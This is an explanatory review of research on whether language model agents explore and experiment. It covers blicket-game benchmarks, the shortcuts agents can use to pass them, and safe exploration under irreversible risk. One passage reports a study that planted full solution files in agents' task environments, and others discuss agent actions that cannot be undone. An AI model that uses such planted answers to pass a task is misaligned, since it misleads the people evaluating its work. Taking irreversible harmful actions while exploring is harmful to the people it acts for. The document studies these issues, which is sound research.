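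Agents sometimes rechecked what they had written in their notes. Agent 9 had noted as fact that the rock couldn't be placed, but tried again from a different height and succeeded, which gave it a step for reaching the Spire. While idly watching the simulation's clock, agent 1 noticed that it ran at only about a tenth of the speed the agent had recorded. The agent then rechecked other measurements it had marked as verified and corrected its figure for how high it could jump. Still, the agents rarely deleted anything they had written.

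They could also offer explanations where none were needed. One agent decided that the ring flew farther than other objects because its stable shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage, but the island has no aerodynamics. There was probably nothing to explain, because the agent had compared measurements that weren't alike. Controlled comparisons are meant to prevent this mistake, and no one was there to point it out.

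### Did the instructions make them curious?

The obvious objection is that the agents were, in effect, asked to explore. Each agent started with a file describing its character, which included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." An agent that explores after reading this may only be playing the part.

Cloos and colleagues ran five more Opus agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. They also gave the original file to five agents running GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and five running Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in Kimi Code. These agents did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded making a picture on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or editing their files.

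Describing a curious character was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for varied activity. The choice of model seems to matter more, although the coding assistant changed along with the model. By contrast, the small model that Nachkov and colleagues used looked around only when the prompt encouraged it to.

The objection applies more strongly to the experiments. Agents in every condition received a blank notes file with instructions to separate what they had verified from what they suspected, and to note the evidence for each hypothesis and what would confirm or refute it. That is close to an instruction to experiment, and the five extra agents still had it. The researchers also compared only which activities those agents took up, not how many hypotheses they tested or how well. Nobody yet knows whether the agents would have run the same experiments if the notes file had come without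 these instructions.

Without the automatic messages, an agent would have finished its turn and waited. So the study tests how an agent fills its time when it has to keep going, whereas a child can wander off.

### Agents with a job to do

Unprompted curiosity would be more useful if agents stayed curious when given a task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a complete solution to each task's environment, for example as a file called "solution.sh". They recorded whether agents came across the solution and whether the agents then opened or used it.

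| Type of task | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Working in a computer terminal | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Fixing software bugs | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday tasks in simulated apps | over 90% | under 7% |

In the simulated apps, the help text explicitly stated that a certain command returned the full solution. This text appeared in 97.5% of runs with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but the model used the command in 0.5% of runs.

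Another AI model read the agents' reasoning and found no case in which an agent had rejected the solution because it suspected a trap or a form of cheating, though either would be a sensible reason to avoid such a file. In the runs where agents didn't use the solution, they mostly didn't mention it. They could use it well when the researchers put it in the prompt.

More reasoning helped with the terminal tasks, where gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort and 37% at high effort. Giving agents a special tool for editing files made them less likely to investigate. Three methods of training agents to take more notice of the unexpected all failed.

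These results seem to conflict with the behavior of the agent that investigated a six-unit discrepancy in the height of a block. The models may partly explain the difference, since Engländer and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A, all weaker than Opus 4.7. The situations also differ, because investigating a surprising file distracts an agent from its assigned job, while the agent on the island had no job and could make investigating the surprise its plan. No study has put the same model in both situations.

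### Is it curiosity or only variety?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language model agents aren't curious. Once trained, a language model is a fixed function that turns the text so far into probabilities for what comes next. Sampling several answers, searching through alternatives or adding old notes to the prompt changes what the agent does but not the function. On this view, the agent tries different things by chance, not because it expects to learn from them.

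They take their standard from decades of work on curiosity in reinforcement learning. Early agents earned a reward for being surprised, and later ones for getting better at predicting. From this tradition, Amayuelas and colleagues derive four conditions for a curious agent, plus a fifth for one that is curious in an open-ended way:

1. It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
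2. Its predictions improve because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions because it expects to learn from them.
4. It keeps what it has learned after the original observations have left its working context.
5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

Memory alone isn't enough to make an agent experiment. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves programs that work, becomes more capable over time, but nothing in its design makes it choose an action to improve a prediction.

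The argument from the fixed function is weakened by the InfoGain Oracle, which GX-Chen and colleagues wrote for the blicket game. The Oracle is also a fixed program, but it always chooses the test with the highest expected information gain. Only its list of surviving hypotheses changes, and an agent's notes could serve the same purpose. Amayuelas and colleagues accept this in principle, since they credit the WorldLLM system with meeting the first four conditions by revising hypotheses written in plain language, with no change to the model's weights.

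They also allow that a model might learn within its context in a way that meets the first two conditions, but they doubt whether such learning guides what the agent does next. As they describe it, *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) reports training an agent to seek whatever improves a fixed model's predictions, but this worked only when the agent's actions didn't change its surroundings.

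When the relevant computation is hidden inside a model, they say we should conclude that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", not that it is absent. This conclusion is more cautious than their headline claim, and it is the one that applies to the island agents, whose choices come from inside Opus 4.7. They propose behavioural tests for such cases. Cloos and colleagues didn't design their study around these tests, but it provides some of the evidence the tests call for.

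| Condition | Do the island agents meet it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts its surroundings | Yes, at times | Agent 1 stated what it expected before several throws |
| Predictions improve | Partly | It learned which throws go higher, but its estimates of height were off by about 6 units at first and 8 later |
| Acts in order to learn | Not demonstrated | The falling throw fits, but it is a selected example |
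| Keeps what it learned | Yes | Skills survived hourly resets and disappeared when researchers deleted the notes |
| Decides what to investigate | Partly | Agents chose their own questions, within a world and a note-taking format that people had designed |

The third condition separates curiosity from mere variety, and it is the hardest to establish from a transcript. Over 30 hours, an agent acting for all sorts of reasons would probably run a few informative tests, and readers remember those. Researchers could check this better by following the bead study by Cook and colleagues and giving some agents, but not others, notes that explain why a block thrown during a jump goes so high. If the agents act in order to learn, those without the explanation should throw more blocks on the way down from a jump.

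## Can an agent pass these tests without experimenting?

An agent that names the right blickets may have identified them by experimenting. It may also have taken a shortcut, which is a way to score well on a test without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Clever Hans, for example, read his questioners' faces. Agents can take at least six shortcuts in these tasks, and researchers have found controls for most of them.

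### Knowing the task from training text

A language model trained on text about blicket detectors will have learned that they usually follow an OR or an AND rule, and that psychologists tend to be more interested in the AND rule. New names, such as "zerpdas" or the "nexioms" in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, make the task harder to recognize. GX-Chen and colleagues kept the word "blicket" in their text game, but this only slightly weakens their main finding, because recognizing the task could explain why a model succeeds but not why it fails.

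Changing the answer from game to game protects better, because a model can't have read which two of the four objects are blickets this time. Liu and colleagues' random variable names and the random roles in *ACED* serve the same purpose where familiar names would give hints. A model may still have read about a method for finding the answer, which is harder to control for.

### Being told which rules are possible

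Four objects make 16 combinations, counting the empty machine. If a machine could either light up or stay dark for each combination, there would be 2^16, or 65,536, possible rules and 16 bits of uncertainty. Only 26 of them are OR or AND rules with at least one blicket, which leaves about 4.7 bits. By this count, a sentence that names the two kinds of rule removes more than two-thirds of the uncertainty. The count exaggerates the hint's effect, because nobody would find all 65,536 rules equally plausible, but the hint clearly helps a lot.

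Researchers can withhold the hint until the agent has finished exploring, as they did with the people in the nexiom study, or run the same agent with and without it. Kosoy and colleagues' online study came closest to this with-and-without comparison, using two groups of children. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* gave every agent the hint, so its perfect scores on the standard games show only that an agent can choose between rules already described to it.

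### Trying every combination

An agent that moves one object at a time can visit all 16 combinations of four objects in 15 moves, without repeating any. GX-Chen's game allows 32 moves. An agent could therefore follow a fixed sequence, consider the light's responses only at the end, and still collect all the evidence without choosing any test based on what it had yet to learn. With five objects, the same approach takes 31 moves, and *Separable Pathways* allows 75 steps.

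With eight objects, trying every combination takes 255 moves, far more than the 32 allowed. Adding objects is therefore an effective control against this strategy, and so is limiting the number of tests or charging for them, as Liu and colleagues did. Without such limits, trying everything doesn't show that an agent is a poor experimenter, since a person with four switches and enough time might reasonably do the same.

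### Guessing

The chance of guessing right depends on how much the player knows and on the quiz questions. The table covers the case where two of the objects are blickets.

| What the player has to name | Player knows there are two blickets | Player doesn't know how many |
|---|---|---|
| Blickets among four objects | 1 in 6 | 1 in 16 |
| Blickets among four objects, and the rule | 1 in 12 | 1 in 32 |
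| Blickets among eight objects | 1 in 28 | 1 in 256 |
| Blickets among eight objects, and the rule | 1 in 56 | 1 in 512 |

A player can do much better than this with a prior belief that happens to fit. Someone who always assumes an OR rule will be right about every OR machine. In the nexiom study, DeepSeek chat got everything right in 11 of 24 OR games but only 1 of 24 AND games, about what guessing would achieve. If the study had used only OR machines, as *ACRE* and IVRE did, the model would have looked like a mediocre experimenter instead of one that fails at almost every AND game. Testing both rules and reporting the results separately controls for this.

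Chance can be surprisingly high in more complicated tasks. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, gave agents a table of measurements of four to seven variables. Agents could then buy a few interventions, each of which set one variable to a chosen value, before drawing arrows from causes to effects. The score, known as F1, combines the share of the agent's arrows that are right (precision) with the share of the true arrows that it found (recall):

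F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | Observation only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical program | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Random graph, using no data | 23.6% | 23.6% |

GPT-5.4 did no better than a program that drew arrows at random. On average, that program joined half of all pairs of variables. When a pair it joined had a true arrow, it got the direction right half the time, so it found a quarter of the true arrows. Its precision, the fraction of its arrows that were correct, was higher when a larger share of the pairs in the true graph had arrows. In the smallest graphs, five of the six pairs had arrows, so a random arrow was right about 42% of the time. In the largest, 9 of the 21 pairs did, so it was right about 21% of the time. Deb and colleagues used sparser graphs, which reduced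 the random score to 16.9%.

GPT-5.4 averaged 9.3 errors per graph, however, and Sonnet averaged 7.3, compared with 8.2 for the random program. The true graphs had 6.8 arrows on average, so an agent that always submitted a graph with no arrows would have averaged only 6.8 errors, one for each missing arrow. It would also have scored zero on F1, which is a good reason to report both measures.

Comparing the columns is more useful than comparing the scores with chance. Being able to intervene tripled the statistical program's score but didn't help either model. Sonnet beat the random program, but it did at least as well by watching as by experimenting, so its score isn't evidence that it can experiment. Its score appeared to drop when it intervened, but with 48 graphs this may be noise. Taking away an agent's ability to intervene is a simple control that would suit most of the tasks in this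 literature. *ACED* suggests that stronger models released since this study intervene much more effectively.

### Knowing the subject

Tasks meant to make discoveries about real things can't use random names. In several studies, a language model agent chooses which genes to switch off in human cells to find "hits" that change some feature of the cell. The agent chooses a batch, sees the results from an existing dataset, and chooses again. A model trained on a lot of biology will find hits even if it ignores every result.

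The control is to shuffle the results, so that the agent sees the right number of hits attached to the wrong genes. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, found that this made no difference. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 79 hits with both true and shuffled results. On another, it averaged 52 with true results and 58 with shuffled ones. Its choices evidently came from its prior knowledge.

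*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) repeated the control with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could test 1,000 of about 8,000 genes over ten rounds.

| What the agent saw after each round | Average number of hits |
|---|---|
| True results | 29.3 |
| Shuffled results | 18.4 |
| No results | 20.4 |
| Genes picked at random, for comparison | 11.0 |

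Background knowledge alone nearly doubled the number of hits, and seeing true results added about as many again. The older Sonnet 4.5 gained little from seeing results, finding 21.8 hits with them and 20.1 without. About 45% of the genes it proposed weren't in the dataset, and the software replaced them with random ones, so it may have learned something from the results but been unable to act on it.

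The software also helped Sonnet 4.6 by listing the most common opening letters in the names of the hits so far. Related genes often have names that start with the same letters. The shuffled control can't separate the model's learning from the software's help, because shuffling the results also makes the list uninformative. Finding more hits also doesn't necessarily require isolating a cause. The agent did well largely by finding one hit in a group of related genes and then testing the rest of the group.

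Later studies haven't settled how well models use experimental results. Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, conclude that leading models do use them to some degree, but less well than a program trained for the purpose on 1,349 earlier experiments. On 20 newer experiments, the model GLM-5.1 found 4.0 times as many hits as random choice, and the trained program found 4.8 times as many. The best results came when a language model chose the first three batches and the program chose the rest. With GLM-5.1, this combination found 5.3 times as many hits as random choice. That would make sense if the model mainly contributes what it already knows. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) replayed 36 protein assays and detected no advantage of repeated feedback over a single recommendation from a language model, although the data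 couldn't rule out a small one.

### Reasoning well from any data

In the four-object blicket game, random moves provide nearly all the evidence an agent needs, so it can pass the quiz by reading its record carefully. Passing therefore shows that the agent can interpret evidence well, but not necessarily that it can experiment well.

Some benchmarks give the model no chance to experiment. *BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) turns 19 classic developmental tasks into multiple-choice questions, including the blicket detector, Schulz and Bonawitz's study of play, and Chen and Klahr's fair tests. The questions are for "baby" language models, which learn from small amounts of text such as speech to children. Of the two models tested on the 11 blicket questions, the smaller answered 7 correctly (64%) and the larger answered 8 (73%). On the questions about exploratory play, the smaller model scored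 55% and the larger scored 36%.

Dhole considers most of the tasks trivial for leading models in written form, and offers the benchmark as a diagnostic tool for small models. The benchmark can't show whether small models experiment, and it may not always show whether they reason from evidence, since an answer's wording can make it more likely regardless of the question. Testing the models on a version without the evidence would show how much the wording contributes to their scores.

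Researchers have to score an agent's sequence of tests and results, as well as its final answer, to tell a good experimenter from a good reader. Otherwise, they would count the weak models in Causal Discovery Bench as successes when those models named the right causes after ruling almost none of the candidates in or out.

Agents that barely experiment can also get high trajectory scores. Deb and colleagues measured how efficiently agents used interventions by dividing the smallest number needed by the number the agent made, capped at 100%. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet both scored 100% when they had statistical tools, mostly because they ran so few interventions, and an agent that ran none would get the same score.

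A safer standard requires both a right answer and enough evidence for it. In a blicket game, a program can check whether the agent's results rule out every other distinguishable hypothesis. An agent that guesses right before it has enough evidence would fail. One that collects conclusive evidence at random would still pass, so researchers would also have to compare its tests with those of a random program.

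### Following a written procedure

An agent can also run good tests because someone told it which ones to run, as the coached models did in Liu and colleagues' study. A fixed procedure may work well until the agent meets a problem the procedure wasn't written for.

The routine of testing four objects singly and, if none works, in threes fails under the XOR rule that Jhaveri and colleagues included in their games. If A and B follow this rule, each lights the machine alone, but together they leave it dark. An agent following the routine would find that A and B work and that C and D don't, then stop and answer "A OR B". An agent that understood the routine would know that it works only if the rule must be OR or AND. Unless someone had told it that the rule was one of those two, it would test A and B together before answering.

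The control is a machine on which the familiar procedure gives the wrong answer. The changing rule in *Separable Pathways* is a partial example, because an agent that stops after its usual checks may miss the change.

| Shortcut | Control that exposes it | Who has used the control |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the task from training text | New names, random labels and new answers in each game | Kosoy and colleagues; *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*; Liu and colleagues |
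| Being told the possible rules | Withhold them, or compare learners with and without the hint | *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, with people; Kosoy and colleagues, with children |
| Trying every combination | More objects, fewer moves or a price for each test | GX-Chen and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Guessing, or a prior that happens to fit | Both rules, a random player, no interventions or shuffled results | GX-Chen and colleagues; Deb and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues; Wainrib and colleagues |
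| Inferring well from any data | Score the tests separately, or give several agents the same record | GX-Chen and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Following a written procedure | A problem on which the procedure fails | *Separable Pathways*, in part |

### A yoked control for agents

The human observers in the nexiom study were yoked controls, but the same design doesn't work well for language model agents. If agents read only a history of tests and results, the agent that ran the tests and an agent given a copy of its record read the same text. Any difference between them would have to come from something else, such as reasoning the first agent had kept from earlier turns.

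It would be more informative to change the results and see what the agent does next. The following design is a proposal, since no blicket study appears to have carried it out in full:

1. One agent explores a machine, and the researchers save its first few tests.
2. They give those tests to two copies of a second agent. One copy sees the real results, and the other sees what the same tests would have shown on a machine with a different rule.
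3. Each copy chooses its own next test, continues exploring and answers the quiz.
4. The researchers check whether the copies' next tests and conclusions differ in the way their results call for.

In the three-object game, for example, both copies see that somebody tested A. If A lit the machine, four of the 11 rules remain, and the best next test is B or C alone, worth 1 bit. If A left it dark, seven rules remain, and the best next test is a pair of objects, worth 0.99 bits, compared with 0.86 for B alone. An agent that chooses tests according to what it doesn't know should therefore tend to pick a single object in one case and a pair in the other, whereas an agent working through a fixed list would pick the same test in both.

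Existing studies have done parts of this. GX-Chen and colleagues gave models other explorers' records but asked only for conclusions. The gene studies measured later choices, but shuffling can produce results that make no biological sense, which an agent might be right to distrust. Using results from another possible machine avoids that problem.

### Do language models discover anything?

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, raise a more basic objection that none of these controls would address. They argue that people should think of language models as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, rather than as individual agents. Such technologies pass on what people have already found out. To find out something new, a learner has to act on the world and change its beliefs when the results contradict them.

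It can be hard to tell from the outside which of these has happened. As they point out, a student who answers an exam question correctly may have an understanding that would help with new problems, or may only remember the lesson well.

Their evidence included a study in which participants had to choose an improvised tool, such as something to hold a hot cup of coffee with when there was no cardboard sleeve. A coffee lid is associated with coffee but wouldn't help, whereas a plant pot would. In problems like this, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. Language models were nearly as good as people at saying which objects go together, but much worse at choosing the useful one. Models also struggled to identify blickets from written descriptions of tests children had run.

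Those were models such as GPT-3.5 and LaMDA, and GPT-5 has since solved blicket games more reliably than adults. The full title of the paper's published version, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, ends with "Cannot (Yet)", which leaves room for such progress. But the argument doesn't depend on the old scores, because training text is full of people changing one thing at a time, repeating doubtful tests and ruling out alternatives. A model that does the same may be passing on a method that people discovered, just as a library passes on facts.

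Yiu and colleagues also suggest that if a model trained on human text can do something, imitation may be enough to acquire that ability. By this reasoning, GPT-5's results suggest that a learner can pass the blicket test by imitation, and don't show that GPT-5 discovers things as children do. The argument is a serious challenge to the test, but it is hard to refute, because any success can count as one more thing that imitation can achieve.

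### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that someone could in principle learn from a textbook of past experiments how to investigate something new, if the textbook teaches a way of experimenting that is sure to reveal what causes what and a way of using the results to reach a goal. The learner doesn't need to have seen the new causes before, because their own experiments will reveal them.

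One study tested this with a small simulated system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as high as possible. The learning agent never acted during training and only learned to predict the expert's next action from recordings.

In all of those recordings, D had no effect on E, directly or indirectly. The researchers then let the agent act in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. The agent experimented, found the link, and used it to raise E almost as much as the best possible action would have.

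Lampinen and colleagues also checked whether the agent was taking a shortcut, such as repeating the earlier action that had produced the highest value of E, repeating the one that had changed E most (reversing it if necessary), or relying on correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's strategy more closely than any of these. In a follow-up, the agent needed to intervene when it met a new system, rather than merely observe.

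The expert's experiments in this task were a fixed routine, so the agent didn't have to decide what to test. Another task required a little more, because only five of its ten variables mattered in each episode, and a signal indicated which five. The agent learned to test each of those five once and leave the others alone, even for sets of five that had never appeared in training. It adapted its experiments to each episode, but only by following the signal.

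The last experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. The model had to work out whether colour, shape or texture made an object the right one to pick. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of these features were ever the answer. It could then experiment and choose correctly when the third feature was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had also selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar features.

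Their explanation is that passive learners can learn from other people's interventions, not only from correlations. Someone who reads a scientific paper, for example, can learn the results of an intervention without carrying it out. Text includes many reports of what people tried, what happened and why.

Later evidence fits this account, with some reservations. When Jhaveri and colleagues trained models on well-chosen tests from a number game, the models got better at the blicket game too. Edwards and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, on recordings of GLM-5.1 choosing genes. Its hits rose from 2.65 to 3.56 times the number expected by chance, and further training by trial and error raised them only to 3.69. But some of the gain may have come from learning useful biology or how to format its choices, rather than from learning a better strategy.

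The recordings have to contain good experiments, though. In Kosoy and colleagues' companion study, an agent that imitated recordings that contained little exploration learned almost nothing useful. Lampinen and colleagues expect active learning to produce more robust strategies than passive learning. Most current language models have been trained both ways, so we can't tell from their success what reading alone would have achieved.

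### Is a learned method a shortcut?

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Lampinen and colleagues show that an agent can learn a method from others and then use it to discover something nobody had told it. This contradicts the claim that models trained on human data can only repeat what is in it. But it doesn't show that an agent could have invented the method, and their agents plainly didn't.

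Most scientists use methods they learned from others, and so did the children whom Chen and Klahr taught to run fair tests. Those children still deserve credit for experimenting, because what they found out depended on what the springs did and they could apply the method to new materials. An agent that learned its method from others should also get credit if it meets both conditions.

A learned method would therefore be a shortcut in a test of whether an agent can invent a new way of finding things out, but not in a test of whether it can find out how an unfamiliar machine works. Blicket games can't measure that kind of invention because they offer the agent only a fixed set of tests. The preschoolers with the glued beads and the island agent with its falling throw came closer to inventing a method. But the idea of comparing two throws that differ in one respect was certainly in that agent's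 training text, and children have also watched other people try things out.

None of this shows that agents and people experiment in the same way. For the three-object game, someone could make a card listing the best next test for every possible set of results. With 11 rules to tell apart, the card would need only ten entries. An agent that followed it would choose informative tests, change its next test when the results changed and always reach the right answer, so it would even pass the proposed yoked control. The card would not work if someone added a fourth object.

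For that reason, an agent's success on many different, unfamiliar machines is more convincing than a perfect score on one. Even then, its behaviour only narrows down how it might be succeeding. Researchers can narrow this further by editing what an agent has stored, as Cloos and colleagues did with their agents' notes, which they couldn't do with a child's memory.

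## What do these tests tell us about safe exploration in the real world?

An agent could pass under every one of those controls and still be unsafe to give access to a company's files. In the standard blicket games, no action can do harm. The agent can put any object on the machine and undo this by taking it off. An agent that never considers what its experiments might damage does as well as one that always does, so these games don't measure restraint.

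Many real actions are harder to take back. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that software can filter out a harmful sentence a model has written, but not an email an agent has already sent or a payment it has made. Circumstances also matter, since deleting a file is less serious if there is a backup. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes classifying agent actions by whether they are reversible. *AURA-Eval* (2026) adds that the same request can be safe or unsafe depending on whom it affects, its consequences and whether anyone can still step in.

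Safe exploration means learning about an environment by acting in it without causing unacceptable or irreversible harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it among five practical research problems. Its example is a cleaning robot, which should try different ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. According to the paper, common exploration methods either pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, without trying to avoid danger. Programmers can forbid particular disasters, but only the ones they anticipate.

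### Information gain ignores harm

Expected information gain has the same gap. In an invented version of the three-object game, which starts with 11 possible rules, object B has a cracked case, and there is a 5% chance that it will permanently short-circuit the machine. Testing A alone and testing B alone are each worth 0.95 bits, so the information-gain oracle ranks them equally.

To take the harm into account, someone has to value it in the same units. Suppose the machine's owner would give up 20 bits of information to avoid losing it. The simplest rule subtracts the expected harm:

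net value of a test = EIG(test) − P(harm) × size of harm

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0.95 bits | 0.95 bits |
| Chance of breaking the machine | 0% | 5% |
| Expected harm | 0 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Net value | 0.95 bits | −0.05 bits |

Testing B is now slightly worse than doing nothing. If the chance of damage were 4%, the test would be worth 0.15 bits, and the agent could run it. The agent could also run it if the owner valued the machine at 18 bits instead of 20. Knowing about blickets doesn't help the agent estimate the chance of damage or how much the owner values the machine.

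An agent that planned several tests ahead would have some reason of its own to protect the machine, since it can't learn anything more from a broken one. But this reason is weak, because the whole game offers fewer than 3.5 bits of information. A 5% risk of losing them all is an expected loss of at most 0.17 bits, and this falls to zero by the last test. The agent would also have no reason to avoid damaging things it isn't studying.

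### A price on harm or a limit on risk?

A designer could instead rule out every test that has more than a certain chance of irreversible harm, and let the agent choose the most informative of the rest:

choose the test with the highest EIG among those with P(irreversible harm) ≤ α

If α is 1%, the agent can't test B however much the owner values the machine, so nobody has to work out how many bits the machine is worth. A fixed limit also prevents a large enough reward from justifying a disaster. If the machine is valued at 20 bits, an agent that subtracts expected harm instead would destroy it on purpose to gain 21 bits. A yes-or-no result can't provide that much information, but a test with many possible results can.

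The limit treats a permanent scratch and an explosion alike. If every option, including waiting, carries too much risk, the limit permits none of them. Small risks also add up. An agent that runs 100 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of harm, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. To keep the risk of the whole series below 1%, the designer would have to set the limit for each test at about 0.01%.

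Both rules depend on P(harm), which an agent in an unfamiliar place usually doesn't know. If it has never met a cracked object, it may put the risk at zero, and then both rules allow the test. If it assumes the worst about everything new, neither rule lets it learn much. It also can't safely measure the risk by trying. If each try has a 5% chance of causing harm, ten tries will all go well about 60% of the time. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, the agent would need 299 tries without an accident.

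Before acting, it is better to look for evidence about the danger in a way that does no harm. *SafeCommit* (2026) examines this in a small artificial benchmark, where an agent's memory of its situation may be out of date, contradictory, deliberately corrupted or based on permissions that have since changed. Some methods let the agent run a simple yes-or-no check first, like looking up when someone last edited a file.

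| Method | Acted unsafely | Didn't act | Checks per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust one version of events | 41.2% | 0% | 0 |
| Hold back when memories conflict | 19.2% | 32.7% | 0 |
| Apply a 5% risk limit, without checks | 2.5% | 52.8% | 0 |
| Use up to one check, then act | 4.8% | 0% | 0.64 |

The risk limit made unsafe actions rare, but the agent did nothing in more than half of the episodes. A single check was nearly as safe and never left the agent idle. The benchmark's designers don't expect real agents to produce the same figures, because the checks in their artificial world have exact, predictable outcomes.

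### How childhood keeps mistakes cheap

Young children don't know what is dangerous either. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) argues that a long, protected childhood lets them explore anyway. She starts from the trade-off between exploring and using what you already know. For example, going back to a favourite restaurant gets you a good meal but no new information, while a new place may be worse or better. It makes sense to explore early, when a learner knows least and has the most time left to use what it finds.

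A learner that explores early also does so when it is least able to withstand its mistakes, unless somebody else protects it from the consequences. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, while human children don't support themselves until at least 15, even in foraging societies. Parents, grandparents and others feed and protect them in the meantime.

Their presence may also change how much risk a young learner takes. Gopnik cites experiments in which young rats approached a cue that led to a shock rather than an uninformative one, while adult rats did the opposite. The young rats were especially likely to do this when their mother was there. A later study found that a parent's presence had a similar effect on preschoolers.

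*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) measured both what players lose by exploring and what they learn from it. A machine showed a happy face for some blocks, called "zaffs", and a sad face for others. There were 16 blocks, four each of black striped, black spotted, white striped and white spotted. Children started with four stickers, and adults with four stars that counted towards a small cash bonus. For each block in turn, the player decided whether to put it on the machine. A zaff earned the player one sticker or star, and any other block lost them two. Players who left a block off lost nothing, but didn't find out whether it was a zaff.

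In one version, every block was a zaff except the white striped ones. A player who loses two stickers on a white striped block may conclude that all white blocks are bad. She then avoids the white spotted ones too, so she never finds out she is wrong. The researchers call this a "learning trap".

The clearest comparison comes from an experiment with 64 children aged four to seven and 45 adults. For each of the first four blocks, players chose whether to try it, then guessed whether it was a zaff before seeing any result. The researchers found no difference between the children's and adults' guesses, but the two groups acted on them differently.

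| Age | Chance of trying a block they expected to be bad | Share of all zaffs tried | Average stickers or stars at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 76% | 89% | 8.75 |
| 6–7 | 29% | 77% | 10.53 |
| Adults | 6% | 70% | 11.16 |

Both groups of children were more likely than the adults to learn the true rule for the blocks in the game, though not significantly more likely to apply it to new blue blocks. But the youngest children finished with significantly fewer rewards than the adults.

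At any age, players who tried more blocks learned more. In a final experiment, children who saw the kind of evidence adults had collected learned like adults, and adults who saw children's evidence learned like children. So the children's advantage seems to have come from what they tried rather than from better reasoning about the results.

The adults may have been too cautious even if they cared only about winning stars. Suppose a player thinks that white spotted blocks have a probability *p* of being zaffs. If only one is left, trying it gains *p* − 2(1 − *p*) stars on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 2/3. If all four are still to come, a good result on the first is worth four stars, because the player can then use the other three. Trying the first one is therefore worthwhile if 4*p* > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/3. A player who thinks the block has a 40% chance of being a zaff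 should try it early in the game but not at the end.

The study can't show how children treat serious danger, because the worst possible result was losing two stickers and no block could end the game. In the three experiments in *What's in the Box?*, preschoolers' decisions to explore depended on the possible outcomes and on whether they would learn something useful, so they aren't simply reckless. Even so, parents still protect children from serious dangers, for example by covering electrical outlets.

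### Playgrounds for agents

The equivalent for an AI agent would be a playground, such as an isolated copy of a computer system that someone can reset. The agent can learn which actions break things by trying them, and researchers can see how it explores before its mistakes can do real damage. The island agents had a playground like this, where an hourly reset brought the ring back after one of them threw it so hard that it disappeared into the ocean.

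Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied agents that explore before they receive a task. The agent has up to 100 steps to look around a simulated household, a science laboratory or a crafting game. It then writes a summary of what it found, which goes into the prompt for the task. The researchers score the exploration by the share of important places, objects and possible actions that the agent discovers:

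coverage = checkpoints discovered / all checkpoints

To compare explorers fairly, they gave each one's summary to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how much its success rate changed.

| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in the small model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |

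Poor exploration could be worse than none, apparently because an incomplete summary distracted the model. Training on tasks also made Qwen3-4B explore less. When the researchers alternated this training with practice that rewarded coverage, its success rate rose from 73.9% to 77.2% without a separate exploration phase, and reached 79.5% with one.

The coverage score counts discoveries but not damage. If one checkpoint were learning that a vase is fragile, an agent would earn the same credit for smashing the vase as for reading its label. That scoring makes sense in a simulated house, but an agent that has learned to try everything might do the same in a real one, though the study doesn't test this.

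Facts an agent learns in a practice environment may not hold outside it either. For example, a practice version of a payment system might ignore duplicate orders that the real system would charge for. Ye and colleagues created a similar mismatch by moving objects and changing how things worked in the household game. Performance fell, but least for an agent that had practised exploring and could look around the altered house first. So an agent does need to explore the place where it will work, even though nothing there protects it from its mistakes.

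### Language models among hazards

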